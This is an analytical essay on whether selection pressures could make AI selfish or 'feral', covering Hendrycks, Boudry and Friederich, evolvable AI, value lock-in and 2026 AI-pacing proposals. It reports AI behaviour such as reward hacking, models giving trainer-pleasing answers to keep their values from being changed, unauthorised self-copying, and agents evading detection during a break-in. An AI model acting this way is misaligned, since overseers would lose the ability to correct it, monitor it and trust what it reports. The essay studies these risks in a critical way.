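To argue that competition already erodes safety, Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models acquired abilities that their makers discovered only after release. Each step improved performance and made the systems harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for better results, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

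### What Hendrycks means by selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the parasite's next host. The fluke does this without malice, and similarly, an AI that takes over a person's job often counts as selfish even if it has no goals beyond doing the work.

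In an appendix, Hendrycks adds that he often calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans. A population of AIs could therefore be honest with one another, share resources and sacrifice themselves for each other, and still be selfish in his sense. He concludes that AIs will spread at humans' expense, but this leaves open whether they would have altruistic values and whether a future full of them would contain much kindness.

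### Why AIs' altruism might not extend to humans

Reciprocity favours helping only those who can help in return. Hendrycks expects AIs of roughly human ability to gain from cooperating with people, but far more capable ones to gain little. He compares this to humans and ravens, which seldom cooperate because they have little to offer each other. AIs could still reciprocate with each other.

Kinship would work against humans too. Hendrycks observes that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that cows have benefited little from this. He writes Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness instead of smaller. Overall genetic similarity is also not the relatedness that the rule refers to. An AI can spread its dispositions through kinship by helping another copy of the same model, but not by helping humans, however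 large the benefit, because humans can't carry those dispositions.

On group selection, Hendrycks doubts that teams of humans and AIs would beat teams of AIs alone once humans have nothing to add. He concedes that varied groups often make better decisions than uniform ones, but says that adding toddlers to a jury of adults would not improve its verdicts. Competition between groups may also make their members hostile to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees, and AIs might regard humans as the outsiders.

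Some people hope that intelligent systems would reason their way to morality. Hendrycks thinks this would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. Any of these conditions could fail. For instance, an AI that concluded that it ought to maximise total pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds.

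These arguments mostly concern a time when humans no longer decide which AIs survive. Until then, an AI that helps people can gain a great deal, because people run more copies of it. If helping reduces an AI's copies by $c$, and people notice and respond with probability $q$ by running $b$ more, helpfulness spreads when $qb > c$. This condition has the same form as the one for reciprocity. For it to hold, humans must control the copying and recognise real help, but they don't need to be as clever as the AI.

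### The remedies Hendrycks prefers

Hendrycks places more hope in incentives, artificial consciences and institutions, although he thinks each has gaps and recommends using several together.

Incentives, the objectives that developers use in training, are easy to get wrong. An AI that received points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same three targets endlessly, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. An objective can also reward good behaviour only during tests. Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits during tests because their software detected the testing and changed how the engine ran.

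An artificial conscience is a separate module that examines each action an AI is considering and blocks the immoral ones, even when no human is watching. Researchers could also use other neural networks to inspect an AI's internal workings for signs of deception. But Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems that evade these checks. A system might believe that a dangerous plan is safe, and even a perfect lie detector would then detect no deception.

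One institution he suggests is an "AI Leviathan", in which many AIs band together to stop any one of them from seizing power, as groups of humans have done against bullies. This works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. It also relies on AIs cooperating well, and if they cooperated against humans the result would be catastrophic. He also wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation and to reduce the competition that produces the selection pressure.

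### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but think little follows from this. Dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have far more puppies than others. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

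Boudry and Friederich draw on a 2009 book in which Godfrey-Smith placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully traits pass on and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Some populations are clear examples of Darwinian evolution, while others are marginal cases. Boudry and Friederich consider AI development a marginal case. Engineers partly understand what a change will do, so variation is directed rather than random. They can also redesign a system in one large step, whereas evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small ones. And companies constantly borrow from rivals, so AI systems don't form separate family lines.

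They think the most important difference is who does the selecting. Under domestication, humans control which individuals reproduce, so selection favours whatever the breeder wants. A population becomes feral when it escapes that control, and selection then favours whatever helps an individual survive and multiply. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI chose what to build and release, not because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

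Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. An AI that served a ruthless owner perfectly would be fully domesticated. They claim only that competition among AI developers does not by itself breed systems that care about their own survival and power. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs competing unsupervised for many generations would probably become selfish in that sense, and would resist people who tried to switch them off.

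A selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich accept this but reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the scenario can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers ever noticing and correcting it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

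This reply is a strong answer to the worry that hidden ambition will build up gradually, but a weaker one to the worry that people will reward some traits by mistake. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that the pressure for helpfulness has made AI systems "sycophantic", meaning that they flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. Such flattery doesn't require a secret motive. Humans did the selecting, and the systems still became worse for their users in one respect, much as Hendrycks predicted for systems that only appear useful.

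### Whether competition makes technology less safe

Boudry and Friederich also point to industries that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and serious lapses can ruin them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although some critics predicted that nuclear power companies would cut corners to build reactors cheaply.

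Boudry and Friederich admit that reactors can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in a great many. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than neural networks. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI may be harder to make safe, but they do not conclude that selection will favour selfishness. For thousands of years, breeders produced tame animals without knowing about genes, although some of their experiments went wrong and produced poisonous potato varieties.

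AI also differs from air travel in who bears the harm. Airline passengers are at risk in a crash, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. A company that buys an AI to write persuasive advertisements or find legal loopholes may profit while other people bear the harm. In such cases customers' preferences don't favour safety, so it has to come mostly from regulation and liability. This is roughly what happened with nuclear power, where strict rules helped to keep designs safe.

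### Who sets the fitness criterion

*Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, restated Hendrycks's worry more carefully. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and ferality. But Müller and colleagues think that current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios, and that evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, since viruses are dangerous without any intelligence.

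Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray created in the early 1990s, is a clear example of an ecosystem. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, though they remain confined to the machines that run the simulation. Nobody scores the programs or chooses which should survive, so any change that gets a program copied more often spreads. Tierra soon produced parasites, which used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves, and then parasites of those parasites.

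Müller and colleagues see a more recent system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), as a step towards this. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write software. At each step it picks an agent, uses a language model to rewrite its code, and tests the new version. Successful versions join the archive and can become parents of later ones. Because the agents' task is programming, getting better at it also makes them better at improving agents.

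Boudry objects that people still set the selection criterion. An agent's reproduction depends mainly on its scores on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, which humans chose. An agent that was good at surviving but bad at fixing bugs would leave no descendants. He seems right, although a criterion chosen by humans can fail to measure what they want, as the boat race shows. The table compares the cases.

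| Population | Main source of variation | What decides which variants multiply | Traits it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Mutation and recombination | Survival and mating | Mostly selfish ones |
| Dogs | Mutation and recombination | Breeders | Usually tameness, sometimes aggression |
| Tierra | Random changes to code | Competition for memory and processing time | Fast copying, parasitism |
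| Darwin Gödel Machine | Rewriting by a language model | Scores on tests that humans chose | Programming skill |
| Commercial AI models | Design and training | Developers, customers and regulators | Usefulness, obedience, flattery |
| Feral AI (hypothetical) | Self-modification, borrowed code | Access to computers, escape from removal | Probably evasion and acquisition |

Feral AI could also evolve much faster than feral animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, explains that AI could pass on improvements acquired during its lifetime and make them by design instead of relying on lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might identify abilities it lacked, then find and incorporate code that supplied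 them.

### Many breeders and imperfect controls

One of the objections Müller and colleagues make to the comparison with domestication is that farmers select sheep for wool and cows for milk, which has little effect on whether farmers can control the animals. Developers select AI for intelligence, which is what allows humans to control other animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have been far better than any human for decades and are no harder to control than before. But this example favours Boudry's case, because chess programs can only play chess. An AI selected for running companies or breaking into computers gains abilities that would also help it escape supervision, whether or not it has that goal.

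They also object that nobody is in overall charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose parameters are public, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all shape what spreads. A firm may select its model for docility, but a platform may then select modified versions that keep users engaged, and another user may select versions that evade filters. Boudry compares this to farming, in which thousands of breeders worked without a plan and the result was still domesticated. He adds that people who want different things will breed AIs in different directions, which makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish.

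That is reassuring only if every line stays under its owner's control, and having more breeders makes it more likely that one of them will be careless and let a line go feral. Boudry's point is better as a description of the present than as a reason to expect it to last.

The objection that Boudry takes most seriously concerns control itself. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In the same way, any imperfect method of containing evolving AI favours variants that escape it. Suppose that a variant that ignores its restrictions multiplies 5 per cent faster per round of copying than a docile one, and that inspectors remove a share $d$ of such variants in each round. The variant spreads only if

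$$1.05\,(1-d) > 1,$$

which means that inspectors can stop it by catching about 5 per cent. If they catch half, it vanishes quickly. Now suppose that a few of these variants behave well whenever anyone is looking, so that inspectors catch only 1 per cent of them. They multiply about 4 per cent faster than docile systems. Starting from one in a million, they would make up half the population after about 357 rounds, which is less than a year if each round takes a day.

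A developer who discovers one selfish system can delete the whole line and return to an earlier saved version, so that any hidden selfish variant would have to evolve again from scratch. This works only if the developer controls every copy, which nobody does once a model's parameters are public or it has begun to copy itself elsewhere.

Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and that eliminating it completely will be very hard. He doesn't think this would be the end of the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Well-behaved AIs would help hunt down the feral ones. A feral AI would need to improve extremely fast to win permanently before anyone could respond.

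Computer viruses are weaker evidence than they seem. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most computer viruses replicate without any source of variation, so they have hardly evolved, and human programmers had to write the new ones. Parasites are also an uncertain guide. They usually spare their hosts because they need them, whereas feral AI would need people to maintain power stations and data centres at first, but perhaps not for ever. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no allies as clever as their hunters, whereas humans would have domesticated AI on their side.

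### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry that condensed these replies, and a response from Müller and colleagues. By then both sides agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagreed about how close it was and how much evidence was needed before acting.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, which says that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They think governments should base policy on the worst outcome that experts consider possible, since that includes the collapse of society. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that precaution can also cause deaths. He cites the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots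 than the vaccine did. He accepts that catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment, and both sides support the most relevant policy, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI.

They differ more about testing. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures very hard to find. Basic statistics supports this. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After a million clean tests, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times in a billion uses. Boudry replies that animal breeders worked in the same ignorance. That is true, but a badly bred animal can't do damage on the scale that Müller and colleagues fear.

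The reply cites experiments by Pan (2025) and Air (2026) as evidence that ferality may be near. In these experiments, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. Müller and colleagues say that this ability did not evolve, but that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. For such evolution to occur, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they pass on, and keep multiplying for many generations without anyone shutting them down.

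The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think that the ability to deceive gives AI leverage over people, which it could use to acquire further abilities, including replication. Boudry thinks that present models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories as human writers would. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives predators because its genes spread when the trick works. Boudry argues that a language model has no such stake, since its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone, and that its programmed goals are narrow and temporary, unlike the permanent drives of an evolved animal.

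Commenters on Boudry's essay pointed to an incident from the same month, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. One commenter wrote that the agents stole credentials and used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to evade detection, and called this functional self-preservation. Even on that account, the agents were protecting their work on a task and had no drive to multiply for its own sake, which partly supports Boudry. But the incident also shows that a temporary goal can be enough to make AI break out of confinement, even if it was never selected for escaping.

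His claim about stakes is also too strong. If a misleading answer earns a higher reward in training or wins more customers, the disposition behind it becomes more common in later models. Rana and Singh (2026) write in a letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that deception matters more when deceptive variants can persist, combine and undergo selection across many uses.

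Rana and Singh propose judging how close a system is to uncontrolled evolution by asking "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its memories, tools or instructions persist in later versions, whether it can change them, whether something such as rewards or popularity selects among the results, and whether it can act on the outside world. By these criteria, a weak model that keeps and copies its own notes might be closer to uncontrolled evolution than a much more capable one that starts afresh for every user. They would also require developers to record each system's ancestry.

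### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

Hendrycks and his critics treat humans and AIs as separate populations. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has proposed that they could become parts of a single unit, as two microbes once merged to form the complex cell. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that as humans and AIs grow more dependent on each other, selection might act on the pair rather than on each separately.

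According to *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the transition would require only that people and their AI devices keep adapting to each other in ways that affect how well they do, and that parents pass on a copy of their device's contents to their children. Families would then differ in their combination of human and AI, children would inherit that combination, and some combinations would leave more descendants than others.

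If this happened, an AI could spread only by helping its family to have children who survived, so its reproductive interests would match the family's. This would protect humans even from AI far more capable than they are, which none of the mechanisms Hendrycks considered could do. Their happiness would be less secure, because an AI that persuaded its owners to have ten children they didn't want would spread very successfully.

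An AI's interests would match a family's only as long as the AI passed mainly from parent to child. If it can also copy itself to strangers' devices, it can spread while neglecting or harming the family that uses it, as an infectious parasite does. Present AI is much closer to this second case, because companies supply the same model to many millions of people, and the number of children a user has doesn't affect how many copies run. New versions also appear many times within one human generation. Hendrycks also considers partnerships that benefit both sides, such as corals and the algae that feed them, but he expects selection to undermine any dependence on humans that people impose on AI artificially.

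### Models that consider their successors

Whether AI stays domesticated depends on who controls what each generation of models inherits. Developers have less control over this than they may intend. OpenAI intends its specification of how models should behave to cover only the next few months, and Anthropic expects its equivalent to change. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.

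Models may also influence what their successors inherit. In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that a model sometimes reasons about how its conduct in training will shape its successors. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, models sometimes change their behaviour because of how it will affect later versions, and in some cases describe those successors as future versions of themselves.

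For example, a model in training might think one answer is right but expect its trainers to reward another. It might give the answer it expects them to reward so that training doesn't change its values. It could do this to protect goals it believes its developers want it to have, but the same reasoning would protect bad goals just as well.

A model that did this would not have gone feral, since developers would still decide which models to train and release. But the possibility weakens Boudry and Friederich's argument that an AI would have to be selfish already before it tried to subvert its own breeding. A model might protect its values from change because it thinks they are good, or because it thinks its developers want them. The analogy with dog breeding doesn't cover this possibility, since dogs don't change their behaviour in front of a breeder to influence their puppies' temperament.

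If models became good at this, they would pass on their values more faithfully, and selection among different lines of AI would have more lasting effects. This would protect kind values as much as cruel ones. But if a model was wrong about what its developers wanted, the developers would have to discover the mistake from behaviour that the model had already adjusted to avoid correction.

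## Whether selection could be stopped or steered

The arguments about patience, values that disadvantage their holders, and selfish AI all depend on competition lasting long enough for selection to favour some values over others, but it might not last that long. If people could control who multiplies and who takes what from whom, a value could survive without helping its holders compete.

No one in the Stone Age could have stopped the spread of farming, but Assadi thinks future people might be able to stop or steer selection. He identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. A compromise still counts as a chosen future if the leading powers would have accepted it beforehand, but not if they only approve of it afterwards. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive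 Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he says that whoever lives in the future will probably think it reasonable, however it came about.

### World government

A government with a monopoly on force throughout civilisation, including any settlements in space, could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. For example, it could forbid owners from making so many copies of brain emulations that wages fall to the cost of hardware. But it might not use this power.

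Assadi sees some reason to expect a state that rules the whole world. The largest units of organisation have grown over time, from single cells to animal societies and from bands of foragers to a world economy that a few powers dominate. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to last to stop or steer selection. If it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape life for most of the time that Earth will support it.

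National elites might voluntarily give up power to global bodies, which now rely mostly on mild rewards and penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are seeking weapons. A new ideology might also unite the world. In the year 600, someone wondering who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires without foreseeing the rise of Islam.

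The other route is conquest, and AI could make it much easier. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. That is too high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same factor would take a country from 15 per cent to only about 76. Reaching 95 would take about six times as much relative growth. AI that improves its own design might make that possible, but several countries might accelerate at once.

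Even a country with 95 per cent of world output might not be able to dominate the world. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. But if only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

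### Agreement among rivals

Rivals sometimes limit competition without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They watched for violations and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

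Agreements about military power are harder. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why rational states fight wars that leave both worse off. Suppose that two countries dispute resources worth 100, that war would do 10 worth of damage to each, and that both know the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any split that gives the first between 50 and 70.

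They may still fail to agree because they have different information about their strength, and proving one's strength can reduce it. A country that showed its rival how its nuclear missiles would survive an attack might help the rival to destroy them. They may also fail because they cannot commit to keeping an agreement. If the first country receives 60 and uses it to raise its chance of winning to 80 per cent, its threat to fight is then worth 70, and it can demand more. The second country can foresee this and may fight while its chances are better.

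AI might ease both problems. Negotiators could use it to work through complicated bargains, and cryptography might let a country prove one fact about its forces without revealing others. Rivals might also jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but each would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking nuclear warhead inspection software designed to secretly pass fakes. The winning program altered how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could count as a warhead.

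Assadi is not convinced that advanced AIs will, as some people expect, coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code, because a neural network's workings may be nearly as opaque to the network itself as a person's brain is to that person.

Another proposal is for each party to deposit money that it forfeits if it is caught breaking the agreement. If cheating would gain a country \$10 billion and inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of catching it, the deposit must exceed \$25 billion. This works for limits on pollution, where the gain from cheating is modest, but not when a country could gain control of the world by cheating, because no deposit is large enough and the winner could take the money back.

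Agreement would be easier if people wanted more similar things. Assadi considers three ways this might happen: better social science could settle political disputes, which may be mainly about facts; investigation could uncover moral truths; or people could arrive at the same values by reflecting carefully on their own. Wealth might also help, since people who have plenty gain less from seizing more. But that depends on human psychology, which competition could change, since growing markets favour investors who keep wanting more. Agents with locust-like values, who want only to grow, would have even less reason to be satisfied.

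### A strong advantage for defence

If defenders can keep what they have against much stronger attackers, groups can ignore their rivals and live as they like. Some foragers on remote islands, such as the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Space might restore this kind of isolation. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers the possibility that, much sooner, star systems will be easy enough to defend that whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. It estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy they could reach.

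Altruists could benefit from this if they competed hard until they were safe and only then spent their resources on what they valued, as Christiano hoped. But strong defences preserve whatever distribution of power exists when settlement ends. If settlers claim stars on a first-come basis, the race to claim them may already have favoured people who care only about expanding. Selection would also continue inside each territory unless its rulers controlled who multiplied there. Assadi adds that people might have to give up consumption now for security in the very distant future, and may be unwilling to.

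### The lower bound

Assadi thinks it is hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions failed. Anyone who agrees can calculate a minimum probability for such a future. Write $G$ for a world government, $C$ for strong coordination, $D$ for a strong defensive advantage and $E$ for an evolutionary future. Then

$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no }G)\; P(\text{no }C \mid \text{no }G)\; P(\text{no }D \mid \text{no }G,\ \text{no }C).$$

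The result is a minimum because even a world government might let competition continue. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, so those in the table are only illustrations.

| View | No world government | No strong coordination, given no government | No strong defence, given neither | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful about all three | 80% | 80% | 70% | 45% |
| Mixed | 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% |
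| Hopeful about all three | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Confident only about coordination | 60% | 5% | 50% | 1.5% |

Someone equally hopeful about all three needs to be almost 80 per cent confident in each to get the bound below 1 per cent. Very high confidence in just one would also be enough. Assadi argues that few people have good grounds for either kind of confidence.

The conditions in the formula matter because the failures are not independent. The mistrust that prevents a world government will probably also prevent treaties, which raises the second number. But if no one has conquered the world, strong defence may be one reason, which would lower the third number.

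These figures assume that neither human extinction nor an AI takeover happens first. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them will, the mixed view's 21 per cent falls to about 17. The bound also assumes that uncontrolled competition leads to a future almost nobody would have chosen. Christiano's argument about patience is a reason to doubt this. If that argument has a one in four chance of being right, the original 21 per cent falls to about 16.

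### How AI could hold values fixed

Human institutions drift because their founders die and their successors disagree with them, or read the founding documents differently. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could remove these causes of drift. Forethought sets out how a dominant power might use it to preserve a constitution:

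1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it the means to enforce it, for example by building every military and police robot to obey it.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time and have it check whether later versions, which have gone on learning, still hold the same goals.

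The final step would be like asking the people who wrote the United States constitution what they meant, instead of asking judges born two centuries later.

Error correction makes the storage extremely reliable. If a model consists of a trillion binary digits and each digit has a one in a million chance of changing between checks, a single copy would pick up about a million errors. With three copies that fail independently, and a majority vote on each digit, about three errors would remain. With five, there would be about one error in every 100,000 checks. But error correction also preserves any original flaws, and it doesn't determine how the model should apply an old rule to a situation its makers never imagined.

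Forethought describes other ways to achieve the same result. Rulers who didn't age would never need successors. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also design their children's values, or edit their own so that no evidence could change them. Once people had discovered almost everything they could, new inventions would stop upsetting the existing order.

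However, faithful copying doesn't stop selection, and makes it more effective if rival lines of AI keep competing. Fixed values are safe from selection only if something also keeps rivals from outgrowing the people or AIs that hold them, so Assadi's three conditions still matter. AGI could also help restrain rivals, by enforcing a world government's laws or a treaty that two countries had both built into their armed forces.

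Forethought thinks that a short period of secure power could become a permanent one. A government that is likely to survive for 10 years could use that time to secure its power for another 20, then another 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is only 35 per cent, and it approaches zero as more periods pass.

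### Rot and renewed competition

Hanson concedes in *On Evolved Values* that people could avoid having descendants who consciously value reproduction above all if they stopped evolution. He sees no other way to avoid this, but he doesn't think stopping evolution is worth it. It would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, which he thinks might slowly rot.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson bases this worry on how other complex systems age. Programmers keep adding features to software until parts that were once separate depend on one another. This makes each change harder, and eventually the owner replaces the whole system. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Industries and whole biospheres keep improving because new firms and species replace old ones, but a world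 government would have no competitor to replace it.

This is a list of analogies, and Hanson leaves open whether a simple government made of separate parts could avoid the problem. Large systems can also recover. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified and reorganised, and a descendant of that code later spread across Europe. An AGI might reorganise laws and software far more often. Resetting the AGI to an earlier version would undo harmful changes but also erase useful learning, so it would need to keep its goals fixed while updating its skills.

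A world government could also avoid rot by allowing some competition. Assadi points out that a future people have chosen can still include firms competing for customers and politicians competing for votes, as long as someone set up the competition deliberately. The government would then be steering selection, much as breeders do when they domesticate animals.

Even a government that never decayed might lose control on meeting another civilisation. Hanson expects humanity's descendants to eventually meet aliens who have been expanding through space, and competition would then resume. Assadi credits Finnveden with the same point but sets it aside. A civilisation that had given up growth to preserve its values might be weak by then. Strong defences would protect it, which is another reason the balance between attack and defence matters.

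### Fixing the wrong values

Stopping selection protects whatever values are dominant at the time. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Its people would also have no free country to compare it with, so the state could survive even as it decayed.

Forethought adds that such a state might not need to spy on anyone, because it could design its citizens to be loyal. People who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and a dictator would never have to answer critics. Even without a dictator, people who could design their descendants might build in the moral errors of their own time. This would end a source of moral progress, because new generations have often been more open to better moral views than their parents.

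Hanson used to take some comfort in thinking that governments were too incompetent for any world government to last long. He became more worried when he considered futarchy, his own proposal for a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, another Overcoming Bias post, he imagines a world futarchy meant to preserve itself and keep its residents happy. It might be very good at preventing rivals, even as its population lived comfortably and shrank towards extinction.

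All this makes it unclear whether altruists should want selection to stop. A decent world would gain a great deal from protecting its values, but competition might be a cruel world's only hope of improvement. Assadi is cautious about world government for this reason and suggests that coordination among many powers may be more promising. He also doubts that anyone can do much. If competition drives history more than leaders' decisions do, a decision to stop it may have little effect.

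### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

AI companies now face a smaller version of this problem. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They weren't asking for a slowdown yet. According to the statement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

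In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further by calling for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

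Later that month six companies and President Trump signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that it was voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the White House was considering making it binding. The United States also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November Amodei outlined laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself. He still opposed a pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

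These events show that fierce rivals can recognise a shared danger and accept some inspection. That is a necessary step, since no agreement to slow down can hold if the parties can't detect cheating. But the accord sets up checks without setting a common limit on speed, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty. Assadi's condition is much more demanding, because it would require an agreement that covers every serious competitor and lasts as long as competition could otherwise change values. Billions of digital minds, or settlers around distant stars, would also be harder to monitor than a few companies that depend on large data centres.

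Slowing a race also doesn't change which competitors win it. Amodei's older idea of a "race to the top" comes closer to steering selection. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This makes safety an advantage only while companies need recruits who care about it, and they may need fewer as AI does more of the research.

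Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if developers used it to improve alignment. Selection among human families would change very little in that time. But if AGI later makes values permanent, developers could decide during those years which values it will preserve.

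## What evolutionary theory says about concern for distant descendants

Christiano and Hanson reasoned about planners, organisations and colonists to argue that selection, if it continues, favours patience. Biologists and economists have modelled a narrower question: what discount rate would selection produce if it shaped how much animals, including people, care about the future? The models give the same rate only under strong assumptions. They are more informative about which future benefits are favoured by selection.

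### Relatedness across generations

A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so the relatedness between an ancestor and a descendant halves with every generation. It is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/1,024 for a descendant ten generations on, born about 250 years later. By Hamilton's rule, selection would favour giving up one offspring to help that descendant only if the descendant gained more than 1,024 offspring.

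But descendants also multiply. In a population of constant size, each person has on average two children, four grandchildren and $2^d$ descendants after $d$ generations. Each of them has a relatedness of $2^{-d}$, so the total is

$$2^d \times 2^{-d} = 1$$

in every generation. Something that gave each descendant 1 per cent more offspring would be worth as much to the ancestor's genes in the tenth generation as in the first. A bag of gold doesn't work like this, because more heirs means less gold for each. A cure for a disease might, because any number of descendants can use it.

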